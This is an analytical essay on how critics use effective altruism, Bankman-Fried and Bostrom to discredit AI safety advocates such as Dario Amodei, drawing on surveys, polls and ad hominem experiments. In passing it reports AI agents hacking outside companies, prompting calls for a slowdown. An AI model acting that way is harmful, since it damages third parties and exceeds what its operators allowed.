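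Trump also asked, with suspicion, why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own companies. One obvious answer is that they are worried. Another is that they expect the rules to hurt their competitors more. Sacks and his co-hosts hinted at this second answer when they linked the alarm to the growing threat from open-source AI, which people can download and run without paying Anthropic or OpenAI. Their complaint is hard to reconcile with Trump's, because a rule that cripples Anthropic wouldn't help it much against competitors. Which complaint fits depends on the rule. A costly licence for every developer would protect the largest companies, while an audit that applies only to the most powerful models would mainly burden those companies.

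### Why the campaign settled on Amodei

Like Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk called for slowing AI development, after AI agents had hacked outside companies. They compete with Amodei, so they are unlikely to all support a plan designed to help Anthropic beat them. Such a plan could still help all the large companies against small ones, so legislators still need to read the details. But since Musk shares the position, it probably isn't peculiar to effective altruism. Curi and Caputo also describe AI safety as a concern of both parties in Congress.

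Dislike of effective altruism crosses party lines too. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". Writing in the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle (2026) argued in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* that Trump had criticized the movement for the wrong fault and that its excesses were "far worse" than its fear of AI. A campaigner who attacks effective altruism can therefore expect few people outside the movement to defend it.

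Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies see Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. They think his company employs too many liberals and "strange Californians". Some months earlier, when people at Anthropic asked about a meeting with Trump, officials advised against it because, as one put it, "Dario's a little too weird". Altman and Musk say similar things about the danger of AI, but the memo's portrait of a vegan-friendly movement of foreigner-loving philosophers would not be a convincing attack on either of them.

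Amodei is still an interested party. He runs one of the world's most powerful companies, which is building the technology he warns about, and he stands to gain or lose a fortune from the rules he recommends. Legislators should ask him who would choose and pay the auditors, whether Anthropic would slow down if its competitors didn't, and what it would do if an audit went badly. They should also ask about Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet. That admission is far more damaging to the company than anything in the memo about shrimp, but Trump's allies can't make much use of it while they deny that a plan is needed.

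## How the field responds to discrediting figures

When critics use a person to discredit AI safety, people in the field often deny a tie to that person or play it down. People at Anthropic, for example, were playing down Dario Amodei's tie to effective altruism (EA) a year before Trump's allies wrote their memo linking him to it. People in AI safety have also condemned the discrediting figure, changed what they call themselves, investigated and reformed their own organizations, and attacked the critics.

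A response is informative only if people with something to hide would be less likely to give it. Suppose a charity's biggest donor turns out to be a fraudster. Perhaps 95 out of 100 charities that had no warning would condemn him, but so would perhaps 90 out of 100 that had ignored warnings, so condemnation is very weak evidence that a charity had no warning. If 40 of the unwarned charities would publish an outside investigator's full report, compared with 5 of those that ignored warnings, publication is much stronger evidence, because unwarned charities are eight times as likely to do it.

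| Response | What it costs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Condemning the person | Little, if everyone already despises them; friends or donors, if not | What the speaker wants to be seen rejecting |
| Denying a tie | Nothing, unless a record contradicts it | Very little, unless outsiders can check it |
| Changing the name | Old supporters and some recognition | That the old name had become a burden |
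| Investigating and reforming | Money, embarrassment, sometimes jobs | What happened, if the findings come out |
| Attacking the critic | The goodwill of undecided readers | Whether the critic is careless or biased, but not whether the charge is false |

### Condemning Bankman-Fried

The team that had been giving away FTX's money responded first. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues announced in November 2022 that they could no longer process grants and feared they would have to break many promises to grantees. They condemned FTX's leaders "to the extent that" those leaders had been dishonest, which was a reasonable condition while the facts were still coming out. Resigning was less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because the fund could no longer pay anyone.

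William MacAskill, who had advised the fund without pay and signed the letter, soon went further. In *A personal statement on FTX* (2022), he wrote that if FTX's leaders had misused customers' money, "they entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He quoted his own book and other effective altruists to show that they had long warned against doing harm for a good cause.

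The most popular reply to MacAskill's statement on EA's forum got 267 points, almost as many as the statement. Its writer thought it was fair to feel betrayed but "much more important" for MacAskill to explain his own part. The reply asked whether he had been Bankman-Fried's mentor, what he had checked before joining the fund, and whether he knew about the 2018 dispute at Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Another user objected that professional investors had missed the fraud too, and someone answered that those investors hadn't known Bankman-Fried personally.

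Readers learned little from MacAskill's statement condemning theft, since almost anyone would condemn it. The more useful questions were what he had heard about Bankman-Fried and when, and he took 17 months to answer them.

### Why the leaders went quiet

In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) says that he drafted a post and replies soon after FTX collapsed, but that his lawyers firmly opposed publishing them. He had another post ready by March 2023. By then the law firm Mintz was conducting an investigation for Effective Ventures, the two charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. Mintz's lawyers suggested that they might resign from the inquiry if he published, because his account could influence other witnesses. In 2024 he still felt "pretty clueless" about whether he had been right to wait.

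Effective Ventures also required staff to get central approval before saying anything publicly about FTX, according to *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* by Zach Robinson, who took over the American charity in January 2023. The boards feared that lawyers for FTX's bankrupt estate would use any careless sentence against them. About a dozen projects shared the same legal entities, so one person's candor could have cost them all money. The boards relaxed the rule in stages. Robinson accepts that the silence probably made some people feel that leaders were deliberately hiding information.

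At least one of the delayed answers was harmless. In November 2022 a forum user demanded to know why MacAskill had put Bankman-Fried in touch with Elon Musk about buying Twitter. MacAskill eventually replied that Bankman-Fried thought Twitter would be a good investment and that he had only wanted to introduce the two men. He probably would have lost less trust by answering sooner.

MacAskill says that people who left Alameda in 2018 described Bankman-Fried as reckless and bad at managing conflict, and expected the firm to fail. When it flourished, he concluded that they had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. Some of these critics seemed to agree, since they advised the Future Fund, accepted its grants or kept their savings on FTX. One later wrote of having "conceded epistemic defeat". MacAskill showed a draft of this account to several people who had left, and they told him it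 was accurate.

This is a decent defence against the charge that he knowingly backed a crook. But one commenter pointed out that people who reconciled with Bankman-Fried also gained better access to his money, so the reconciliation is weak evidence that they had changed their minds about him.

MacAskill recalls complaints about how Bankman-Fried ran the business, while TIME's sources say they warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried's dishonesty and relationships with subordinates. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership* collects such discrepancies, along with facts that leaders were slow to volunteer. Around 2017 Bankman-Fried was among the four largest donors to 80,000 Hours and had given at least a tenth of everything it had raised. He also sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill mentioned in a footnote. In July 2022, according to the New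 Yorker, someone warned a private group of EA leaders that Bankman-Fried was under criminal investigation, and the warning got "surprisingly little engagement". MacAskill doesn't recall seeing it. Twenty months after FTX's bankruptcy, no leader had explained publicly who had read the warning or what they did about it.

### What the inquiries found and how much came out

The Mintz lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Robinson (2023) reported in *EV updates* that they found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew about the criminal fraud. The lawyer who led the work, a former federal prosecutor, publicly called this summary "100% true and accurate". Halperin (2023) added that three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues had testified that only they and he knew.

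That testimony supports the finding but also makes it less impressive. If only four people knew about the fraud, nearly every charity FTX funded would pass this test, including any whose leaders had ignored years of warnings. According to Robinson, some of the people who commissioned the inquiry also wanted to learn whether anyone had behaved in ways that should affect whether they kept influential positions. Effective Ventures hasn't published any conclusion the lawyers reached about that. The investigation and related work cost over $750,000 in legal fees, but only one sentence of the findings is public. Robinson explains that publishing more could expose people who had spoken in confidence and waive legal protections.

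The best public evidence comes from a body that Effective Ventures didn't choose, the Charity Commission for England and Wales. The regulator opened an inquiry into the British charity in December 2022 and used its legal powers to demand documents. *Charity Inquiry* (2024) concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently to protect the charity's money. It also criticized them for not requiring new trustees to disclose potential conflicts of interest until October 2022, a month before FTX failed. Two trustees held roles in FTX's charitable operation, so it wasn't always clear whom they were acting for. The regulator found no sign that either had acted against the charity's interests.

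Readers can trust the regulator's findings more because they include both praise and blame. But the regulator was examining how one charity managed its affairs, not trying to establish what individual EA leaders had heard about Bankman-Fried.

By December 2023, the two Effective Ventures charities had also paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Critics can no longer say that the charities are living on that year's FTX money. The payment is weaker evidence of whether they were careless, because it settled the estate's claims against them, and a careless charity would have wanted to settle too.

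Changing who holds power is harder to fake, and every member of both boards has been replaced since the collapse. Robinson told the Washington Post that the organization had reformed its governance by "replacing leadership on the board and the staff". But Rebecca Kagan, one of those who left, says she resigned over how leaders had handled FTX, and described them as "uninterested in reforms or investigations". Counting her departure as a reform is misleading. Robinson was more candid in a longer account, which lists disagreement with the leadership, burnout and a misconduct claim among the reasons for the turnover.

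Other reforms were more specific. Effective Ventures now checks the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000 and takes their character into account. Robinson doubts that this would have uncovered the fraud at FTX, and it probably wouldn't have, but it might have led someone to take the complaints from Alameda seriously. The boards also decided to split up the organization and make its projects independent, so that a scandal at one is less likely to harm the others.

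Robinson opposes a further public inquiry. He argues that people with useful information have legal reasons not to talk, and that an investigator who promised them anonymity couldn't publish the details that would restore trust. He also doubts that an outsider could satisfy a community whose "standards for evidence and reasoning are unusually high". The anonymity problem is real, but the argument about high standards is poor because the inquiry would be about why those standards failed.

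A commenter named Jason, replying to MacAskill, criticized effective altruists' overall strategy. A company caught in a scandal usually stays quiet and hopes people lose interest, but it also removes everyone near the scandal, guilty or not. This is unfair, but it makes a public investigation less necessary because nobody under suspicion is still in charge. Jason thought effective altruists couldn't credibly reject the purge as unfair and also reject a truth-seeking investigation as outside the usual approach. He wrote that the more they protested their innocence without evidence outsiders would believe, "the more guilty it looks".

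### Bostrom's 1996 email

Nobody disputes what the philosopher Nick Bostrom did. As a student in London, he made a demeaning claim about the intelligence of Black people and used a racial slur on the Extropians, an unmoderated mailing list about future technology, during a discussion about offensive ways of saying things. In January 2023 he heard that someone was searching the list's archive for embarrassing material, and he published the worst of it himself in *Apology for an Old Email*.

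He called the email "disgusting", said that it didn't represent his views "then or now", and pointed out that he had apologized within 24 hours of sending it. He then discussed whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups, a question he said was outside his expertise and for others to debate. He also discussed eugenics and listed his publications on human enhancement.

Readers wanted to know whether Nick Bostrom still believed the claim in the email. His apology repudiated the email in general terms and then declined to take sides on the question in genetics, which a philosopher can honestly do, but this left readers to infer the answer. *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI*, a post by an effective altruist, argued that the apology itself had damaged the standing of his Future of Humanity Institute with Oxford, its staff and its funders.

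The Centre for Effective Altruism posted a single paragraph condemning Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" and affirming that "all people count equally". Some members were furious. One accused the Centre of "publicly knifing a long-term colleague", and another complained that it addressed its own community in the language of a press office. A third denied that effective altruists believe all people count equally in every sense, since they often give more weight to saving the young. Others defended the statement, pointing out that it largely agreed with Bostrom's own apology and that trust doesn't require silence when a leader behaves badly.

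The complaint about the language was correct. Someone at the Centre later explained that they had drafted the paragraph as a quotation for journalists, and apologized for posting it on the forum. Still, condemning Bostrom angered some of the Centre's supporters, which makes the condemnation slightly more informative than one of a man everyone already despised. The condemnation did not affect Bostrom's position, because Oxford employed him.

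Oxford told the Daily Beast that it was investigating, but it condemned Bostrom's views "in the strongest terms possible" before the investigation was finished. In August 2023 its investigators told him "we do not consider you to be a racist" and judged his apology sincere. This result comes from an extract, with a gap in the middle, that Bostrom added to his apology. Critics who bring up the email should mention the result, and defenders who cite it should mention its source and the gap. A published summary of the investigators' reasons would have served both sides better.

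The institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter about Bostrom, a farewell notice on the institute's website referred to "increasing administrative headwinds" from Oxford's philosophy faculty. The email is unlikely to have helped, but the claim that the closure was a punishment for it is speculation.

### Anthropic and effective altruism

Anthropic's leaders have mostly denied ties to effective altruism. Curi and Caputo quote Daniela Amodei, the company's president, telling Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles that guide Claude, said that effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he isn't a member.

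None of these statements is clearly false, since people can choose their own labels. But the early ties are on record: Dario Amodei was close to the movement by 2013, his sister Daniela married a founder of its largest funder, and three of its biggest donors invested early in Anthropic. Critics want to know how these ties affect the company. Daniela Amodei's answer is only about the label, so even readers who believe her don't learn who has influence over Anthropic.

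Askell's remark is more useful because Anthropic could help outsiders test it. The company could survey its staff anonymously and publish how many have pledged a tenth of their income, came to the company through 80,000 Hours, or call themselves effective altruists. Small numbers would support the remark far more convincingly than another interview would.

The timing also gives readers reason for doubt. Anthropic was on its way to going public, and an unpopular label is bad for business, so its leaders had a motive to drop it whether or not they had changed their minds. Dario Amodei would do better to say that he was close to the movement in the 2010s, that its donors helped start the company, and where he now disagrees with it. Hostile columnists would quote the admission, but they already have the facts. Open Philanthropy disclosed its co-founder's ties to the Amodeis in 2017, so critics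 could complain about the conflict of interest but could not say it had been hidden.

### Silence, denial and what works better

Critics fault people linked to a discredited person whether or not they deny the tie. They take silence as a sign that someone approves of the person or still belongs to the group, and they treat denial as an attempt to hide the connection. Gyges describes several layers of denial: people who took Bankman-Fried's money say they aren't effective altruists, effective altruists say their ideas about AI don't come from Yudkowsky, and core rationalists call themselves merely "rationalist adjacent". Gyges takes these denials as a sign of how embarrassing the connection is. Some people do hide it, but "adjacent" is also an accurate word for someone who reads the essays, has friends in the community and disagrees with much of what its members believe.

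Silence and denial can't both be evidence of a hidden tie. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an executive is secretly an effective altruist. When asked, 80% of secret effective altruists would deny it, as would 90% of everyone else. After a denial, the probability should be

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 47%.

After silence, it should be

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 67%.

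So a denial should reassure the reader slightly. Someone who thinks secret effective altruists are more likely than other people to deny being one can reasonably become more suspicious after a denial, but should then find silence reassuring. A critic who becomes more suspicious whether or not the person denies it isn't treating the answer as evidence.

Suppose the executive instead publishes a full list of relevant payments, investments and family ties. If 30% of people with nothing to hide would do this, but only 5% of people hiding something would, a reader who saw a 50% chance that the executive was hiding something should lower it to about 14%. These figures are invented, but the resulting ranking of the responses is probably right.

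Some responses also fix the problem critics are complaining about, which a denial alone does not do. If the complaint is that a trustee depends on a donor, replacing the trustee settles it, whatever he privately thinks of the donor. If a charity is accused of keeping stolen money, it can return the money. An outside investigator with the right to publish can settle a complaint about secrecy.

The same test applies to disavowals of violence. Campaigners should condemn attacks on AI executives, if only so that none of their followers think they approve. But a group that secretly welcomed an attack would probably condemn it too. Some rationalists warned people about the Zizians years before anyone died. Those warnings are much more convincing, because the rationalists had no bad press to escape at that point and the warnings could have protected someone.

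### Dropping the name

Some people tried to distance EA from Bankman-Fried before his downfall. A commenter on MacAskill's reflections recalls that people who had doubts about Bankman-Fried in 2021 wanted to call his charity the "Future Fund", without "FTX". That name might have spared the movement some bad press, but the charity's money would still have come from the same source.

Many people have since swapped the EA label for "AI safety", and 80,000 Hours, which used to help people choose among many causes, now focuses on AI. There are honest reasons for this. A security engineer who wants to stop criminals from stealing an AI model may have no opinion about malaria nets or animal suffering, and a legislator shouldn't have to accept a moral philosophy to support safety tests.

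The new label also has drawbacks. People who join under it may never discuss whether AI really is the best use of their time, the sort of question effective altruists used to insist on. If people go further and sneer at EA, someone may look up their old posts. Whether a change of name is misleading depends on what people say when their history matters. A researcher doesn't have to explain that history at a dinner party, but one whose salary comes from an EA funder should mention the funder without being asked when testifying to Congress.

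### Attacking the critics

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused the advocacy group Humans First of being a front through which effective altruists were turning conservatives against the AI industry. One member, who is both a conservative and an effective altruist, angrily urged others to fight back harder against officials who smear the movement. In calmer replies, one person suggested showing how varied effective altruists' politics are, and another thought the best rebuttals would come from fair-minded outsiders. The angry member's involvement partly supports Sacks's accusation, because it confirms that the group has ties to effective altruism. But he is also a real conservative who worries about AI, and Sacks's theory does not easily account for such people.

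Fighting back is fair when it corrects an error or reveals an interest that readers should know about. Sacks's critics can ask about his investments, just as he can ask about Amodei's. But AI safety advocates also attack people personally. Holly Elmore's "Sellout" attacked a man rather than an argument, and Scott Alexander promised to impugn Steven Pinker's honor, though he also answered Pinker's arguments.

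Some defenders of EA hold critics responsible for deaths. At about $5,000 per life saved, a critic who talks someone out of giving $50,000 a year to the best charities would cause about ten deaths a year. This is a reason for critics to be careful, and those who enjoy mocking the movement should take it seriously. But it doesn't show that anything they have said is false. It also doesn't apply to criticism of AI grants, because nobody can convert those grants into lives saved with similar confidence.

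During the controversy over Bostrom, a defender argued that if Bostrom is right about extinction, attacks on the people trying to prevent it do unimaginable harm. This argument is dangerous because it would protect any leader with an important enough cause from criticism. Effective altruists had the same incentive to go easy on Bankman-Fried, because they expected his money to help save the world, and doing so hurt them.

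Émile Torres alleges that people in the movement have harassed its critics. Threats would be much worse than an unfair essay, because they can stop a critic from speaking. As with any group, the weight of the allegation depends on what the messages said, who sent them, and whether any leaders knew. Abusive messages from strangers would be wrong but would reveal little about the leaders, since any movement with thousands of followers, like its opponents, includes some people who behave badly.

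The evidence is firmer that some people within the movement are afraid to criticize it. When Kerry Vaughan repeated former Alameda employees' complaints in a comment under the resignation letter by Beckstead and colleagues, he wrote that he hadn't spoken sooner because he was "reasonably afraid" of making powerful enemies. Two former employees corrected parts of his account in the same discussion, and one of them backed much of the rest. Robinson describes a milder fear among people who face criticism. He says harsh public criticism puts good candidates off joining boards, although people had been overwhelmingly kind to him in private.

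Some of these fears are easier to address than others. Critics can be more polite to volunteers on a board. But when most of the jobs in a field depend on a few donors, an employee may put off a complaint even if nobody has threatened them.

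## What the attacks do to public opinion, trust and funding

An attack on a person may work or fail regardless of whether it is fair. Many critics of AI safety try to lower belief in a claim by discrediting whoever makes it. The best experiments on whether this works are about subjects other than AI.

### Attacks on the speaker

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) asked 439 American college students to rate scientific claims, such as one by a Dr. Martinez that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. The researchers made up the claims or picked obscure ones so that nobody would start with a firm opinion. Each student read twelve of them, mixed in with decoys. Six of the twelve appeared alone, and each of the other six came with a sentence attacking the study, the scientist or both. The students rated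 every claim from 1 (strongly favor) to 6 (strongly oppose) and were told to judge whether it was true, not what they thought of the scientist. The researchers repeated the experiment with 199 adults from 39 states and got much the same results.

The table gives the average loss of belief, in points on that scale, compared with the same claims standing alone:

| What people read | Students | Adults |
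|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial interest in the result | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Other researchers consider the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

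The first four attacks did about equal damage, and the differences between them are too small to be reliable. The last two had no significant effect. Barnes and colleagues had expected a flaw in the study to do more damage than a fact about the scientist. They had also expected attacking both at once to work best, but it worked no better than attacking the study alone.

If people react to AI warnings as they reacted to the scientists in the experiment, Amodei's shares in Anthropic damage the credibility of his warnings about as much as a real flaw in his reasoning would, and Yudkowsky's lack of schooling hardly damages the credibility of his. The guess about Yudkowsky is less certain, because every scientist in the experiment had the title "Dr.", which he lacks.

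The participants reacted reasonably, since they had only a stranger's word to go on, and a stranger who has faked data or takes the manufacturer's money deserves less trust. But all the attacks concerned the scientist's honesty, interests or ability. None mentioned a scientist's love life, fan fiction or former donor in prison, so the experiment doesn't show whether irrelevant attacks work too. Participants also gave their ratings immediately, while voters may hear both sides for months.

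The effects were moderate. Students gave one of the claims an average rating of 3.03 when it stood alone, on a scale where higher ratings mean less belief. A 0.7-point drop in belief would move the rating to about 3.7, just past the scale's midpoint of 3.5. Students would then be closer to undecided than to believing the opposite, though indecision may be enough for someone who wants to stop a law.

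### How a scandal spreads to other people

Critics who use Bankman-Fried against AI safety need the damage to spread from him to people who did nothing wrong. Such damage does spread among scientists. In *Guilt by association*, Hussinger and Pellens (2019) studied innocent researchers who had worked with someone who later committed misconduct. After the scandal, other scientists cited these researchers 8–9% less often than they cited a comparison group. The two economists explain in a pre-publication interview, Retraction Watch's *Work with someone who later commits misconduct?* (2017), that the comparison group had worked with equally eminent but honest researchers. They consider the result causal if their statistical assumptions hold.

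Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, in *Retractions*, tracked citations to older articles on subjects close to those of more than 1,100 retracted papers. These citations fell by 5–10% after a retraction and stayed down. This is weaker evidence of stigma, since scientists have good reason to lose interest in work that builds on a false result. But the fall was larger when the retraction involved fraud or misconduct than when it followed an honest mistake, so scientists were probably reacting to the dishonesty as well as the false result.

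Neither case is much like FTX. Bankman-Fried did no AI research, so no finding in the field rests on data he made up, and his grantees had weaker ties to him than co-authors would. But scientists can judge a colleague's work by reading it, and if even they avoid innocent colleagues, voters who can't assess the research might react more strongly.

People close to the accused may also react more strongly than strangers do. *The Scientific Community Sanctions Sexual Misconduct* covers 210 scientists at American universities who faced public allegations of sexual misconduct between 1998 and 2019. After the allegations, other scientists cited their earlier articles less, and the accused scientists' closest colleagues, particularly the men, cut back the most. Those colleagues presumably knew the work well, and the allegations didn't make it less accurate. Some may have been angry, but others may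 have been protecting their own reputations, as people in AI safety do when they play down a tie to EA.

Charity scandals are a closer comparison. *Once bitten, twice shy* (Chou, Hsu and Myung, 2022) reports six studies, some with real donations. People who had just seen one organization betray someone's trust were less willing to trust another in the same group, even if the two had little in common besides the group's name. The distrust didn't spread to organizations outside the group. An earlier version with the same title (Hsu, Chou and Myung, 2021) describes an economic game in which players betrayed by one partner trusted a different partner less merely because the two partners shared a label.

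These results suggest that the arguments over names matter. If distrust follows a shared label, effective altruists who now say only that they work on AI safety may be protecting themselves quite well. Critics who label everyone "TESCREAL" or part of "the EA formation" remove that protection, whether or not the label is accurate.

Outside the laboratory, donors react less consistently. *The Impact of Sanctioning in the Nonprofit Sector* (Mayo, 2024) examined 177 American charities after the rating site Charity Navigator published warnings about possible misconduct. On average, the warnings didn't change donations to the accused charity, but donations fell by 30% when media coverage increased. Ana Minguez studied regular donors to a single charity and found that bad publicity about charities reduced their donations. Scandals didn't seem to be the main reason donors cancelled altogether, since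 many of those who cancelled had died.

A scandal can help an organization's rivals. According to Outlook Business' *Change of prayers*, the economist Dan Hungerman estimated that the Catholic Church's sexual abuse scandal led to more than $3 billion in donations to other faiths. Many Catholics left their church without giving up on religion. Similarly, a donor who turned away from EA because of FTX might still fund AI safety research at a university.

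### What the public knew after FTX

The FTX collapse could damage EA's reputation only among people who had heard of EA, and few had. Rethink Priorities, a research organization with close ties to EA, began measuring awareness of it before the collapse. Its *How many people have heard of effective altruism* covers a survey of 6,130 Americans in April 2022. Some people claim to recognize things they have never heard of. In a later survey, 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had invented. Rethink Priorities therefore checks whether people who claim to know EA can show it, for instance by explaining it in their own words.

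| Date of survey | Claimed to have heard of EA | Seemed really to know of it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022, before FTX's collapse | 19% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 1–3% |
| July–September 2024 | 12% | under 1% to 2% |
| February–April 2025 | 12% | under 1% to 2% |

The ranges reflect stricter and looser checks, and the checks changed between surveys, so the small differences in the last column mean little. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, which gives the 2022 and 2023 figures, responds to a YouGov poll that put familiarity at 22% without checking whether people knew what the term meant.

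FTX made Bankman-Fried fairly well known, but it didn't make EA famous. In Rethink Priorities' Pulse survey of early 2025, which covered about 5,600 adults, 20% said they had heard of Bankman-Fried and 16% had heard of FTX, both slightly lower than the summer before. Recognition of MacAskill and Bostrom was 1–2%, no higher than for a made-up name. At least ten times as many people recognized Bankman-Fried as could say what EA is. Most people who have heard of him probably don't know that he belonged to a movement, so a columnist who mentions him in an article about AI safety is telling them about the link for the first time.

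Among the few who did know of EA, between 65% and 70% felt positive about it and 20–28% felt negative. Those who had also heard of FTX gave it lower ratings, averaging 4.4 compared with 5.6 under the strict check. The scandal may explain the difference, but people who follow the news closely enough to know about both have probably read other criticism of EA too. The numbers are also small. One percent of 5,600 is 56 people, which gives a margin of error of about

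1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 56) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 percentage points either way. In *Pulse 2024*, only 51% of the people who passed the strict check were positive and 38% were negative. The apparent improvement by 2025 could easily be chance, and Rethink Priorities didn't find a reliable change.

The researchers also gave people who hadn't heard of EA a short, friendly description of it that listed AI among its concerns and didn't mention Bankman-Fried. Of these people, 57% reacted positively and 7% negatively. The positive share was 67% among Democrats and 50% among Republicans. These responses came before the administration's 2026 campaign against EA, which may have introduced the name to more people than FTX did.

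National averages can also hide damage among the people who matter most to a small field. Awareness of EA is higher among people with more money and education, and higher still among those who attended elite universities. Congressional staff and AI researchers often come from these groups. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a June 2023 summary, mentions claims that people in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX. Its authors found this plausible, though one of them guessed that effective altruists in policy overestimate how much outsiders care. A reader asked about plans to survey Bay Area technology workers and AI researchers, and nobody in the discussion knew of any.

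Students seemed largely indifferent to FTX. Of 233 who had encountered EA, 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when interviewers asked what EA was or where they had heard of it. But some students may have thought less of EA because of FTX without mentioning it in their answers.

### Members and donors

The collapse did more damage inside the movement. Rethink Priorities had satisfaction ratings from 951 effective altruists from both before and after it. About 43% gave a lower rating afterwards and 4% a higher one. Two-thirds of the drops were a single point on a ten-point scale. In December 2022, more than 30% of members said they had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders.

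Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* describes a smaller survey of 398 members a year later. Average satisfaction had fallen further, from 6.99 to 6.77, and 31% had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects. Only 2.5% had stopped donating. Of those who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 13% called FTX a very important reason, but more complained about how the movement chooses its causes (22%) or about its leaders (20%). People who had left in disgust were unlikely to answer, so these figures probably understate the damage. By 2024 average satisfaction was back above 7, though some of the recovery could be due to unhappy members leaving.

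Critics caused little of this. Members were reacting to a real fraud and to how their leaders handled it, and they would have been upset even if no columnist had mentioned AI safety.

The evidence about money is mostly anecdotal. In a June 2023 summary, people raising funds for EA organizations reported that by far the biggest effect of FTX's collapse was the loss of FTX's own grants. A couple of large donors had become more cautious about paying for EA's growth, a few were giving more to fill the gap, and most had changed little. One organization even saw more interest from donors. The summary also includes a guess that fundraising for particular causes, which would include AI safety, had hardly suffered. Fundraisers have reason to sound optimistic, and only seven months had passed since the collapse. But six EA-aligned grantmakers gave $1.25 billion to AI and other causes in 2025, so funding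 doesn't seem to have disappeared.

AI safety's funding may have escaped damage because so much of it comes from a few very rich people, a dependence that critics also complain about. These donors know the field well and don't rely on press coverage to judge it. A charity that depends on thousands of small donations is more vulnerable to hostile coverage.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Three polls from the weeks around the administration's campaign found widespread worry about AI:

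| Poll | Date | What respondents said |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | Reported on 23 September 2026 | 63% of Americans believe AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | 73% are somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |
| AP-NORC | Published on 8 October 2026 | 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast, and 8% think it is developing too slowly |

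Nolan and Forlini report the first result. The second comes from Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), and the third from AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

These results are less similar than they look. People might call the risk of AI destroying humanity "moderate" whether they put it at one in ten or one in three. They can be "somewhat concerned" about human survival without holding a strong view. They can also think AI is developing too fast because they fear for their jobs or dislike data centers. None of the three results measures what people think of EA or Amodei, and people can fear AI while distrusting those who warn about it.

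Nolan and Forlini write that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its attacks, and they cite the Politico poll. One poll can't show growth without an earlier one that asked the same question. Even if worry did grow, the attacks may still have worked, because other events could have raised it at the same time. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic six days before Trump's "hoax" posts, AI agents had hacked outside companies, and the heads of several AI companies were asking for a slowdown.

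Suppose that 55% of Americans were worried at the start of September and that this news alone would have raised the figure to 70%. If the attacks then persuaded some people to relax, a pollster might find 63%. Worry would have risen by 8 points even though the attacks had lowered it by 7. It is equally possible that the news alone would have raised the figure only to 60% and that the attacks added 3 points by telling people about a danger they hadn't heard of, which would also produce a poll result of 63%.

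Comparing the parties would help a little, because news about AI reaches everyone but Trump's opinion of it carries more weight with Republicans. If worry rose by 12 points among Democrats and 4 among Republicans, the attacks might have held it down by 8 points among Republicans. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved together, and that Democrats didn't become more worried just because Trump told them not to be. AP-NORC found that majorities of both parties think AI is developing too fast, so by early October Trump hadn't persuaded most Republicans otherwise. But the poll doesn't show how many would have said so without the campaign.

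The attacks might also succeed without changing many voters' minds about AI, if they make Republican senators afraid to support an audit bill.

### A study that could tell

Researchers could separate these effects with an experiment. They would give all participants the same warning about AI and the same proposal, such as outside audits of powerful models, then randomly assign them to four groups. The first would read nothing more. The second would read an attack that links the warning to Bankman-Fried, and the third would read that the person giving the warning owns shares in an AI company. The fourth would read an argument against the proposal itself, for example that audits would help China catch up.

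Everyone would then rate how likely an AI catastrophe is, how far they trust the person who gave the warning, and whether they support the audits. If the second group thinks a catastrophe is less likely than the first group does, personalization has worked, because those readers have learned nothing new about AI. If they trust the speaker less but see the same danger, they are judging the danger separately from the speaker. The fourth group would show whether a personal attack reduces support for audits more than an argument about the audits does.

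The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two groups, when a share *p* of people are worried, researchers need about

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people in each group. With *p* at 63% and *d* at 3 percentage points, *n* is about 4,060, or more than 16,000 people for all four groups. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people, split in half, could reliably detect only a difference of about 8.5 points.

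The researchers should question the same people again a month later, because an effect that fades in a week won't matter much in an election. They could also add one group that reads a denial by the speaker of any tie to EA and another that reads a full list of the speaker's financial interests, to see which reply restores more trust.

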